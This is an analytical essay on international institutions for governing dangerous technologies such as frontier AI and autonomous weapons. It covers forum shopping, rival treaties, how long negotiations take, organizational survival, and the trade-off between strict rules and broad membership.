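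The findings are also consistent with the view that power decides before structure does. American officials can try to keep advanced chips from China regardless of what either government means by safety. Governments can also agree on a particular act without sharing a concept of AI. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents recognized the same danger when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no way to verify this.

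### Whether institutions restrain their founders

If structure only reflected power, institutions would not restrain the states that founded them. Drezner gives several examples of institutions restraining their founders. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. President Bush lifted the tariffs in late 2003, although doing so before an election hurt him somewhat politically. Antigua and Barbuda also won a WTO ruling, against an American ban on offshore internet gambling, but could do little to enforce it.

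The United States lost both cases at the WTO. But the EU, which had complained about the steel tariffs, was ready to impose duties on American exports, while Antigua's trade was too small to put much pressure on the United States. The WTO's rules gave the EU a lawful and limited way to use its economic power, but Antigua won mostly a moral victory. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, but these suggest that power and structure worked together.

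By 1995 NATO's members had approved a plan under which American troops would help evacuate British and French peacekeepers from Bosnia. Richard Holbrooke, the American negotiator, recalled that President Clinton could still have refused to send the troops, but only by putting the alliance at risk. The plan helped push the United States into intervening. If sceptics count every act of compliance as self-interest, including Clinton's protection of an alliance that served American interests, no evidence could count against their view.

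Having more institutions does not always help the strongest state, either. In the symposium that Alter and Meunier edited, Stephanie Hofmann studied the EU's creation of its own defence policy alongside NATO and concluded that the United States would clearly have more influence if NATO were the only such body. Turkey used its veto in NATO to block high-level consultations between the two organizations. Drezner cites this veto in support of his argument, even though Turkey is not a great power.

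### What weak states can win

At a WTO meeting in Doha in 2001, developing countries and health campaigners won a declaration that the TRIPS agreement should not prevent governments from protecting public health. The United States and the EU preferred a narrower text, but after a failed meeting in Seattle in 1999 and the terrorist attacks of September 2001, they badly wanted a new round of trade talks. Developing countries made clear that there would be no round without concessions on medicines. Because the WTO was negotiating on many subjects at once, developing countries could make the kind of trade that Benvenisti and Downs say fragmentation prevents.

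The gain only partly lasted. The United States wrote stricter patent terms into bilateral trade agreements, and in 2006 the charity Oxfam judged that little had changed. Still, Drezner calls this a second-best outcome for the United States and the EU, which would have preferred no declaration.

Negotiations over genetic resources at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) show how slowly such efforts can move. An analysis published by Infojustice attributes the long deadlock there partly to the technical complexity of the subject and partly to fragmentation, which let some countries manipulate the choice of forum and made it hard for small states to form coalitions. In 2024, after more than two decades of work by developing countries, WIPO's members adopted a treaty that requires patent applicants to disclose where the genetic resources behind an invention came from.

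That pace would be of little use against a fast-moving danger. Strong states can impose rules faster, and sometimes effectively. Drezner's example is the Financial Action Task Force, which grew out of a G7 summit and is not based on a treaty. Its standards against money laundering achieved widespread compliance, and the IMF checks whether countries follow them. For a weakest-link danger such as careless laboratories, an imposed rule might protect more people than a fairer one that nobody enforces. Imposing rules would not help much with frontier AI, because the strong states would have to impose them on themselves.

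The best chance to bind powerful states is probably when an institution is founded. Chesterman observes that major institutions tend to follow crises: the League of Nations after the First World War, the UN after the Second, and the IAEA after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Power strongly influences the terms agreed at such moments, but those terms can outlast the balance of power that produced them. In 1945 five victors took permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. Britain and France still have theirs, although Germany, Japan and India now have larger economies, and any of the five can block a change to the Charter. The countries that lead in AI could use its first binding treaty to protect their position in the same way. Weaker states would then need to secure a date for renegotiation before they signed.

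## Does a choice of forums weaken rules or break deadlock?

A state that dislikes the rules of one institution can often turn to another, and strong states find this easier than weak ones. A second forum can let a state escape strict rules it would otherwise have had to accept. It can also bring in a state that would otherwise have accepted no rules, or let a majority proceed when one government is blocking it. The effect depends on what each state would have done without the second forum.

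### Three ways to use another forum

A government is forum shopping when it picks the institution most likely to favour it. In the symposium edited by Alter and Meunier, Judith Kelley describes governments that sought out the election monitors most likely to approve of their elections. Forum shopping changes which institution's rules apply to the government's case, but not the rules themselves.

Forum shopping can still affect the rules over time, because rulings set precedents. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that a government choosing where to file a trade complaint considers the precedent a ruling would set as well as its chance of winning. A victory at the WTO can support later complaints against any member, but other members can also use it against the winner. A government that fears this may file under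 a regional agreement, where the precedent affects fewer of its trading partners, or may not file at all.

Regime shifting is more ambitious because a group of states moves rule-making on a subject to another existing institution to change the rules in the first one. *Regime Shifting in the International Intellectual Property System* (Helfer 2009) applies the idea to patents and related rights. Developing countries that had lost the argument over patents at the WTO obtained statements on access to medicines from bodies such as the World Health Organization, then cited those statements when they returned to the WTO.

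Dissatisfied states can found a new institution if no existing one suits them. Morse and Keohane (2014), in *Contested multilateralism*, call this competitive regime creation. Germany, supported by Denmark and Spain, led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because it thought the older International Energy Agency focused too much on fossil fuels. The United States resisted at first but had signed up by 2013, and the older agency seems to have become more positive about renewable energy. China's initiative for a world AI cooperation organization may be another example.

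### One scale, two forums

Suppose rules on a dangerous technology run from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a complete ban). Forum A requires 7 and forum B requires 4. One state would accept at most 5. Another would prefer lenient rules, but other governments could pressure it to accept 7 if it had no alternative.

| State | Rule if only A exists | Rule if both exist |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept at most 5 | 0, because it stays out | 4 |
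| Could be pressed into accepting 7 | 7 | 4 |

B raises the rule for one state by 4 and lowers it for the other by 3. In a larger group of these two kinds of state, B raises the average only if more than three sevenths of them (about 43 per cent) would have stayed out of A. The average is a reasonable measure when safety depends on everyone's total effort. In a weakest-link problem, a single state outside A would leave the whole group at 0. Adding B would raise the group to 4, which is an improvement even if 99 other states fell from 7 to 4.

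A could do better than B by lowering its own demand to 5, which both states would accept. A second forum is therefore most useful when the existing one cannot adjust, perhaps because its members are deadlocked.

A new forum can also be stricter than the old one. If ten states belong to a treaty with a strictness of 3 and eight of them sign a new treaty with a strictness of 9, no state's rules get weaker as long as the old treaty remains in force. But the two states still at 3 may be the ones that matter most. The scale also measures only states' promises, and a state that promises 7 may do no more than one that promises 3.

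### When a threat to leave is credible

Morse and Keohane explain how states come to challenge a blocked institution. The dissatisfied states need somewhere else to go, and the other members have to believe that they will go. If both conditions hold, the institution will normally adjust unless a member vetoes the change. If a member does veto it, or the others don't believe the threat to leave, the dissatisfied states may go elsewhere.

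A dispute over the UN Security Council's terrorism sanctions followed this path. The Council required all states to freeze the assets of people it had listed as linked to Al-Qaida. In 2002 Sweden tried to have three of its citizens taken off the list, but three permanent members at first blocked the request. Yassin Kadi, a listed Saudi businessman, sued in the European Union's courts in December 2001 and lost in 2005. He appealed, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU regulation that had frozen his assets. The ruling threatened the sanctions in 27 countries.

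In 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases. Every member of its sanctions committee still had to agree before a name came off the list, but from 2011 a name the ombudsperson recommended removing came off unless every member agreed to keep it. By 2013 the ombudsperson's process had removed 26 people and refused three. Morse and Keohane count this as regime shifting led by an institution, though they concede it borders on ordinary non-compliance. The case is good evidence that an outside challenge can break a deadlock, because the Council changed its procedure soon after each of the main rulings.

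Institutions often ignore threats because threats are easy to make. In *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* (2020), Faude and Parizek argue that shifting or creating a regime persuades others because it takes a lot of resources. Suppose that founding a rival body takes 3 units of a coalition's resources. A coalition that cares deeply about the issue would gain 5 units from the new body, and one that is bluffing would gain 1. Only the committed coalition would found it, so defenders of the old institution learn which kind they face. They would learn very little from a speech, since either coalition could easily make one.

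Faude and Parizek accept that a rival institution at first reduces the benefits of cooperation, because states are less sure which rules others will follow. But they argue that it can restart bargaining and eventually lead to an accommodation. In one of their cases, China and its partners set up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank after failing to get enough influence in the World Bank. The new bank opened in January 2016, and within months the two banks had agreed to finance projects together. Rival treaties on a dangerous weapon are harder to reconcile than development banks, which can share a project.

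### Patents at the trade organization

In each of the following cases, governments dissatisfied with one forum turned to another.

| Subject | Original forum | New forum | Main dates | Membership of new forum or treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents and related rights | WIPO | World trade talks, then the WTO | Talks opened 1986, agreement 1994 | All WTO members, now more than 160 |
| Landmines | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Ottawa Convention | Signed 1997, in force 1999 | About 160 |
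| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Adopted 2017, in force 2021 | More than 70 |
| Autonomous weapons | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | UN General Assembly | Talks since 2014, Assembly resolutions since 2023 | No treaty yet |

American companies began to complain in the late 1970s that developing countries did not protect their patents. They first went to WIPO, where each country had one vote and developing countries wanted to lower the existing standards. The United States and its allies then moved the issue into the world trade talks. Morse and Keohane report that developing countries expected a narrow agreement on counterfeit goods. They got a broad one, TRIPS, which they had to accept to gain the benefits of the new trade system.

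The change of forum produced both new rules and new conduct. TRIPS applied to the countries whose laws had prompted the complaints, and *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy* (Sell 2010) describes the domestic institutional changes it required as "profound and costly". India, for instance, had since 1970 allowed patents on processes for making medicines but not on the medicines themselves. In 1997 the United States won a WTO case over India's failure to set up a proper system for receiving applications for patents on medicines. India amended its law in 1999 and began granting these patents in 2005, when its transition period ended.

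Even without the WTO's TRIPS agreement, American pressure might have changed some countries' intellectual property laws, though probably less uniformly. The United States was already punishing countries individually, and in 1988 it imposed tariffs on Brazilian goods over patents on medicines. Brazil adopted a new patent law in 1996, years before TRIPS required it to protect medicines.

TRIPS made intellectual property rules stricter in many countries, but this was not clearly better for all of them. A poor country that imported most of its medicines could lose from stronger patents. More states would have reason to want strict rules on a technology that endangers everyone, but they would still need something like market access to bring in the states that did not want them.

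### Landmines outside the weapons convention

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, regulates weapons that can cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. It works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October, Canada invited governments to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines by the end of the following year. Willing states and campaigners negotiated the ban outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December 1997.

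The United States, China and Russia opposed the ban and never joined, but all three, along with India and Pakistan, eventually accepted the tighter rules of 1996. The result resembles the example with a stricter second treaty. Most states accepted a ban while several large military powers stayed under weaker limits, so the Ottawa Convention was useful without replacing the older rules.

The Mine Ban Treaty was joined by the states that mattered most for protecting civilians after a war, including Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, where mines were still killing people long after the fighting. Mozambique finished clearing its known minefields in 2015, and members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The states that stayed out mattered more for limiting the use of mines in a war between large armies. Russia, which never joined, has laid mines widely in Ukraine since 2022.

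The ban has also lost members. Because of the threat from Russia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they would leave, and their withdrawals took effect over the following winter. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. These governments had accepted a strict rule while they felt fairly safe, but rejected it when they thought they might need the weapon.

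Some restraint may also have had other causes. The United States has used antipersonnel mines very little since the Gulf War of 1991, but that restraint began before the Ottawa Convention. The treaty and its campaigners may have helped it last, but they did not prevent the United States from deciding in 2024 to supply such mines to Ukraine.

### A nuclear ban beside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons for the time being but commits them to negotiate towards disarmament. Many other members lost patience with the slow pace of disarmament. In 2016 they used a majority vote in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, to open negotiations on a complete ban. The nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, and 122 states adopted the new treaty in July 2017.

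None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, nor has any member of NATO. Almost all the states that did join had already renounced nuclear weapons. They accepted some further duties, such as refusing to host another country's weapons, but the treaty does not cover any existing warhead. There is no sign that an armed state has reduced its arsenal because of it.

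Opponents of the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned that it would weaken the Non-Proliferation Treaty by dividing that treaty's supporters. So far no state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to rely on the ban instead, and members of the ban must keep the nuclear inspections they had already accepted. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2015 review conference failed before the ban existed, so the ban cannot have caused that deadlock. The ban has not broken the deadlock or clearly made it worse.

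Supporters hope that the ban will gradually make nuclear weapons unacceptable. Morse and Keohane think that symbolic challenges can sometimes work this way. After the International Monetary Fund lent to South Africa in 1976, the General Assembly passed a resolution of disapproval that had no immediate effect. The resolution may have helped change opinion in rich countries, which later restricted such loans. But those countries gave up little by restricting the loans, whereas a nuclear-armed state would give up what it considers its ultimate protection.

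The Proliferation Security Initiative, by contrast, changed conduct with very little new law. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a vessel carrying North Korean missiles but had to let it go because there was no legal basis for seizing the cargo. The next year the United States and ten partners agreed to cooperate in intercepting such shipments. They also encouraged countries that register many foreign ships to agree in advance to let those ships be boarded. By 2012 the initiative had more than 100 participants and, reportedly, dozens of successful interceptions, although China and India had not joined. Its founders, unlike most supporters of the nuclear ban, had navies and intelligence services that could act on the agreement.

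### The path not taken

These histories show what governments did once they had a second forum, but not what they would have done without it. Alter and Meunier asked their contributors to imagine each subject without overlapping institutions, but the answers did not produce a general theory. Such exercises can rule out a careless explanation, but they rely on the judgement of whoever does them.

Forums receive different cases, so comparing their records does not show which is better at settling disputes. Davis (2009), in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy*, argues that governments tend to take the hardest trade issues to the WTO and settle easier ones elsewhere. Suppose the WTO would settle 95 per cent of easy disputes and 50 per cent of hard ones, while direct talks would settle 90 and 20 per cent. If all the hard disputes go to the WTO and all the easy ones to direct talks, the WTO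 will settle 50 per cent of its cases and direct talks 90 per cent, even though the WTO is better at settling both kinds.

Lists of new institutions also leave out some of the most relevant cases. When members believe that others will leave, and reform the old institution in time to keep them, no new institution appears. When a dissatisfied group has nowhere to go, it may give up. A study that starts with rival treaties will miss both outcomes, so it cannot measure how often the possibility of leaving improves the rules.

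Governments' negotiating instructions would be better evidence, because they might record the strictest rule each government would have accepted. Researchers could also test whether states that joined an agreement changed their conduct more than similar states that stayed out. But instructions usually stay secret for decades, and when only a handful of states have the weapon, there are few similar ones to compare.

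### Autonomous weapons in late 2026

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Chesterman dates the first organized efforts to regulate them to about 2009, when specialists formed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In 2013 a UN human rights expert called for a moratorium. Governments began discussing the weapons in 2014 in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum that campaigners against landmines had left. By 2019 frustrated activists were threatening to leave it again. Cihon and colleagues thought such a move could speed progress, but might also lead to more forum shopping and a weak treaty that nobody implemented.

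The General Assembly has discussed autonomous weapons in parallel with the convention since 2023. In October 2026 a large majority voted for a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The convention had also made some progress in September, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes this as a first step towards treaty talks.

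The convention's review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, though more than 100 states wanted a new law and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating such a treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, says that an all-night session failed to overcome Russia's objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to the United States as well. The 128 parties agreed only to work out an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028.

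No treaty specifically limits these weapons. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reports their growing deployment in Ukraine, Lebanon, Iran and elsewhere. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them because they sympathize with its cause. Armies are therefore establishing practices that a later treaty would have to reverse.

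The choice between forums is partly a choice between voting rules. Suppose the strictest limits four states would accept are 9, 9, 8 and 2, on a scale where higher numbers are stricter.

| Forum | Resulting rules | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus only | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Majority treaty at 8 only | 8, 8, 8, 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Both | 8, 8, 8, 2 | 26 | 2 |

On these figures, the best outcome is a modest rule in the old forum and a stronger one in the new forum, and landmines came close to that. The reluctant state would have to accept the modest rule even after the others had gone further in the new forum. It might refuse, since the states that left would have less reason to keep pressing it. On autonomous weapons, the reluctant states have not yet accepted even a modest binding rule.

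The General Assembly could open treaty negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban. In 2013 it also adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at a conference. The Assembly could end the deadlock over whether to negotiate, but Russia and the United States could still stay out.

An Assembly treaty might then resemble the nuclear ban more than the Ottawa Convention. Many armies could manage without antipersonnel mines in the 1990s, but they are now coming to rely on autonomous weapons. A treaty might still restrain buyers and smaller producers, and it could set a standard for larger powers to adopt later. For at least seven years, supporters have threatened to leave the weapons convention without doing so. By Faude and Parizek's reasoning, the threat will stay weak until a group of states takes on the burden of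 opening negotiations elsewhere.

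## Can a central institution be built in time, adapt and keep its members?

Russia and the United States could hold up a treaty on autonomous weapons because the forum discussing it decides by consensus. Creating a central institution for AI or dangerous pathogens would require agreement from many of the same governments, and so would changing its rules later. Governments have a long record of attempting this, which shows how quickly they have succeeded and how often they have failed.

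### How long negotiations take

Cihon and colleagues illustrate the problem with two rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 countries took 91 months. VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long* gives figures for all the GATT rounds.

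| Round | Began | Members | Months | Average tariff cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva | 1947 | 19 | 8 | 26% |
| Annecy | 1949 | 20 | 8 | 3% |
| Kennedy | 1963 | 74 | 42 | 37% |
| Tokyo | 1974 | 84 | 74 | 33% |
| Uruguay | 1986 | 125 | 91 | 38% |

The number of countries in the first round is uncertain, since the WTO puts it at 23, and the cuts for 1947 and 1949 are for American tariffs only. Even so, the pace clearly slowed, from a cut of 39 per cent per year of negotiation in 1947 to 5 per cent in the Uruguay Round. The growing number of countries was only part of the reason. The 1949 round at Annecy had only slightly more countries than the 1947 round and just as much time, but achieved very little. Negotiators in the Uruguay Round also had to agree on services, patents and the founding of the WTO.

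Regional trade agreements allow a better test because there are many more of them. In their VoxEU article, the economists Christoph Moser and Andrew Rose report that 88 such agreements from 1988 to 2009 took an average of 28 months to negotiate. Negotiations took longer when they involved more countries, especially countries in different regions. The average excludes talks that never reached agreement. WTO members began the Doha Round in 2001 and have never completed it, though they have settled parts of it separately.

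The 1947 deal was also quick because governments began applying it provisionally in 1948, while they were still planning the International Trade Organization that was meant to run it. The US Congress would not approve the organization, so it was never created, and the provisional arrangement lasted until 1995.

Treaties can take longer to enter into force than to negotiate. According to the United Nations (2008), the parties to the UN climate convention decided in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate stronger commitments and adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, but the protocol did not enter into force until 16 February 2005. That was a little over seven years after its adoption (Cihon and colleagues say eight). The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrialized countries that had produced 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States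 refused to ratify, the others could not reach that share without Russia, which took until late 2004 to decide. Its emission limits applied from 2008, 13 years after the Berlin meeting.

The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, entered into force less than 16 months after its adoption in 1987. It too required the main users of the chemicals to ratify, but those states wanted the treaty. A high ratification threshold assures states that their rivals will also be bound, but it gives a great deal of power to the last large state to decide.

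An existing institution can shorten the process. After the Chernobyl reactor accident in April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) negotiated a convention that requires states to warn others of a nuclear accident. They adopted it in September, and it was in force by the end of October. But the duty was light and the accident had just made the need for it clear, so the case does not show that the agency could have imposed limits on reactors as quickly.

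### Fifty years of nuclear inspection

The IAEA took much longer to become the kind of inspectorate that people now want to copy for AI. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission on atomic energy, presented the Baruch Plan for international control of dangerous nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

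The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Hatz summarizes a history by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who blame the failure on excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic political manoeuvring as well as Soviet suspicion. They describe the years from 1944 to 1951 as a brief period when governments took seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive, but it ended before anyone had built an institution.

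In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that governments hand over some of their nuclear material to an agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful uses. Negotiators completed the agency's statute in 1956, and the IAEA opened in July 1957, less than four years after the speech. Eisenhower's proposal moved faster than the Baruch Plan largely because it required much less of governments. The great powers kept their weapons, and the agency inspected only projects that it had assisted or that states chose to submit.

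France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. Hatz reports a comparison by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons and both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the main powers in AI have reached a similar understanding yet.

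In practice, inspectors mostly checked the material a state had declared. Iraq belonged to the treaty and received regular inspections, but after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at the same site as the facilities they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples. Each state decides whether to accept it, and more than 140 have.

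So a central institution did adapt, but 40 years after it opened and only because a war had exposed its failure. The delay did not end in disaster, partly because Iraq had not finished a bomb. Making bomb fuel also takes large plants and years of work, which gave inspectors some chance of catching up, but they would not have that time if a thief copied an AI system.

### How often organizations die

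The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 intergovernmental organizations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39 per cent) had died by 2015, although many scholars have assumed that international organizations almost never die. All 561 had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. Most of the 218 had dissolved, merged with another body or been replaced by a successor. The others had expired under their founding treaties or shown no activity for more than ten years. The average age at death was 23, and 22 per cent of the deaths came within ten years of founding.

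Cooperation sometimes continued after an organization ended. At least 101 of the 218 organizations merged or were replaced by a successor, as the UN replaced the League of Nations. This suggests governments are more willing to start again than many theories assume, though arranging a successor can take years.

A large membership seems to have protected organizations. About 28 per cent of those with worldwide membership died, compared with 41 per cent of regional ones, and organizations with more members were less likely to die. Some of the causation may run the other way, because successful organizations attract members and failing ones lose them. But the pattern also held in the First World War, when the 31 organizations that survived had on average twice as many members as the 16 that did not.

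Across the two centuries, organizations were most likely to die in their first three decades, though age made no difference to survival in the First World War. A new AI agency would face this early risk just when governments needed it most.

A broad mandate may help too, because an organization that loses one task can turn to another. General-purpose organizations had a low death rate, although the statistical evidence is weaker. Yet many of the longest-lived organizations have had narrow technical jobs. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, survived two world wars because states of every kind want their letters delivered. Security organizations were the most likely to die without a successor. An AI agency would do technical work on a security problem, so it is hard to say which group it would resemble. If its inspections affected the balance of power, the record of security organizations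 would be the better guide.

*What Kills International Organizations?*, a later study by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, again finds that outside shocks are a leading cause of death. *The Death of Major International Organizations* reports that major organizations die at much lower rates than minor ones, though it counts 21 deaths of major organizations since 1815.

An international organization can survive the loss of a powerful member and still be unable to do its job. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an organization is more likely to die when a larger share of its members leaves, but that the departure of a region's dominant state is associated with survival. Many such states later return, often after reforms. But if the country with the most advanced AI developers left an inspectorate, the inspectorate might keep its staff and headquarters but lose access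 to most of what it was meant to inspect.

### Organizations that are only half alive

Surviving organizations may do very little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) examined 70 international economic organizations that aimed at free trade among their members, covering 1948 to 2013. She counted an organization as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from factors such as their size and distance apart. "Zombies" still met or kept up some activity, but their members traded less than predicted. Dead organizations showed no activity. Over the period, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

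These shares are not comparable with the 39 per cent in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study, which counted how many organizations had died by a certain date. Gray's test is also specific to trade. The Economic Community of West African States made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper, a role that a measure based on trade would miss.

Age had no significant effect on whether these organizations stayed active. They were more likely to stay active if their staff could act independently and their headquarters was in a city where people wanted to work. Gray measured a city's appeal by the hardship allowance that the US State Department pays its employees there. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous. As conditions in the city worsened, the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts. An AI agency would have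 a harder time, because it would compete with technology companies for the same specialists.

Zombie organizations can recover. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, went 18 years without a full meeting before its members gathered again in 2012. In a 2026 policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record, to tell a temporary lull from a lasting decline. This could give early warning that an inspectorate was declining, if someone also checked whether its inspectors were finding anything.

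### Capture and rigidity

An active institution can still serve the wrong interests. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence on the WHO during the 2009 influenza pandemic as an example of capture. Governments had bought large stocks of vaccines and antiviral drugs, many of which they never used. Journalists found that the drugs' makers had paid some of the experts who helped write the WHO's earlier guidance. The WHO had also kept secret the names of the committee advising it on the emergency. An outside review in 2011 criticized the secrecy and the handling of conflicts of interest but found no evidence that companies had influenced the WHO's decisions. The case is therefore better evidence of weak safeguards than of capture.

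Rigidity is easier to document. Cihon and colleagues note that the International Labour Organization struggled in the 1990s to change who could take part and how it made rules. Governments, employers and trade unions have shared its seats since 1919, and groups seldom want to give up seats they hold.

The Montreal Protocol shows that a central regime can adapt. Its founders distinguished between amendments, which can add new chemicals and bind only the states that ratify them, and adjustments, which tighten the limits on chemicals already covered. If the parties cannot reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds majority can adopt it. Under the original rules, that majority had to include countries responsible for at least half of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after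 formal notice.

In 1987 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons by the end of the century. By 1990 the evidence of ozone depletion looked worse, and they decided to end that use by 2000. Two years later they brought the date for industrialized countries forward to 1996. Panels of scientists and engineers reported regularly on the ozone layer and on possible substitutes, so the parties had a common source of evidence for each decision.

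In practice the parties made these changes by consensus, so the voting rule may have mattered mainly as a deterrent to blocking them. Companies were also developing substitutes, which made faster cuts affordable. The procedure applied only to chemicals already covered by the protocol, so to limit hydrofluorocarbons the parties needed the Kigali Amendment, which binds only the states that have ratified it.

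### Do strict rules keep states out?

Strict rules are hardest on the states that would have to change the most, and these are often the states whose conduct the agreement is meant to change. Negotiators can keep them in the agreement by weakening the rules. The political scientist George Downs and colleagues cite a plan to protect the Mediterranean that won unanimous support after negotiators removed any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution kept increasing.

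Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested whether deeper agreements generally attract fewer members. They coded the texts of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols, counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, and controlled for its subject and how long it had been open. The table shows how much each treaty feature changed the number of ratifications.

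| Feature | Difference in ratifications | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% | Yes |
| Monitoring | +6% | No |
| Enforcement | +6% | No |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | Yes |
| Assistance open to all members | +79% | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | Yes |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% | Yes |
| Use of an existing secretariat | −16% | No |

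Numerical targets deterred states from joining, while monitoring and enforcement apparently did not. If this held for dangerous technologies, it would greatly help the case for a central inspectorate. But Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that most of the monitoring and enforcement in these treaties may exist in little more than name, in which case governments would have no reason to avoid it. They also warn that their sample includes only treaties that governments concluded, and that the hardest problems may never have led to a treaty.

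The very large figure for assistance needs similar caution. Negotiators are most likely to offer assistance in treaties that already need many poor countries as members, so that need may explain both the offer and the wide membership. The result for new secretariats would count against founding a new agency, but it disappears when the sample excludes protocols. Bernauer and colleagues suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may simply be more ambitious. Counting ratifications also gives every state the same weight, but a treaty on advanced AI with 150 members would achieve little without the United States and China.

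The Paris Agreement of 2015 put broad membership ahead of strict rules. Each country writes its own pledge, and no international body can punish it for missing the target. Cihon and colleagues argue that negotiators weakened the agreement for everyone so that an American president could join without the Senate's consent. Nearly every state joined, and the agreement entered into force in less than a year. But a later president could also withdraw without the Senate, and the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Its first departure did not lead others to leave, so the weak rules helped keep the other members in, even though they were designed for the United States and failed to keep it.

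The Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which began work in 2006, was much smaller. The United States, Australia, China, India, Japan and South Korea, later joined by Canada, cooperated on cleaner technology in industries such as steel and cement. Cihon and colleagues report a claim that it helped climate governance by bypassing deadlocked UN talks and winning voluntary commitments from countries not bound by the Kyoto Protocol. The members produced about half of the world's greenhouse gases but accepted no binding limits, and they closed the partnership in 2011. Small groups can agree on stricter rules than large ones, but only if their members want strict rules.

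In theory, a broad, shallow agreement may be worth more than a narrow, deep one. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models both kinds of climate agreement and finds that the broad ones leave everyone better off, even though they end sooner. This result applies to a shared good that members build up over time, such as efforts to limit climate change. A shallow agreement on pathogens, however, might leave the most careless laboratory as dangerous as before.

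The Non-Proliferation Treaty is broad and fairly deep, since almost every state belongs to it and most accept inspections. In return, they gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology and some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs. The superpowers also pressed their allies to join. But India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

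### Rules for technologies that change within months

Suppose the computing power needed to build an AI system of a given ability halves every year, and governments want to restrict systems built with more than a certain amount. The Kyoto Protocol took about ten years from the Berlin meeting to entry into force. After ten years, a developer could build the system that had worried the negotiators with about a thousandth of the original computing power, far below the limit. Under a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, with yearly meetings and six months' notice, the limit would be at most about 18 months out of date. The developer would still need a little over a third of the original computing power, so negotiators could allow for the change by setting a lower limit at the start.

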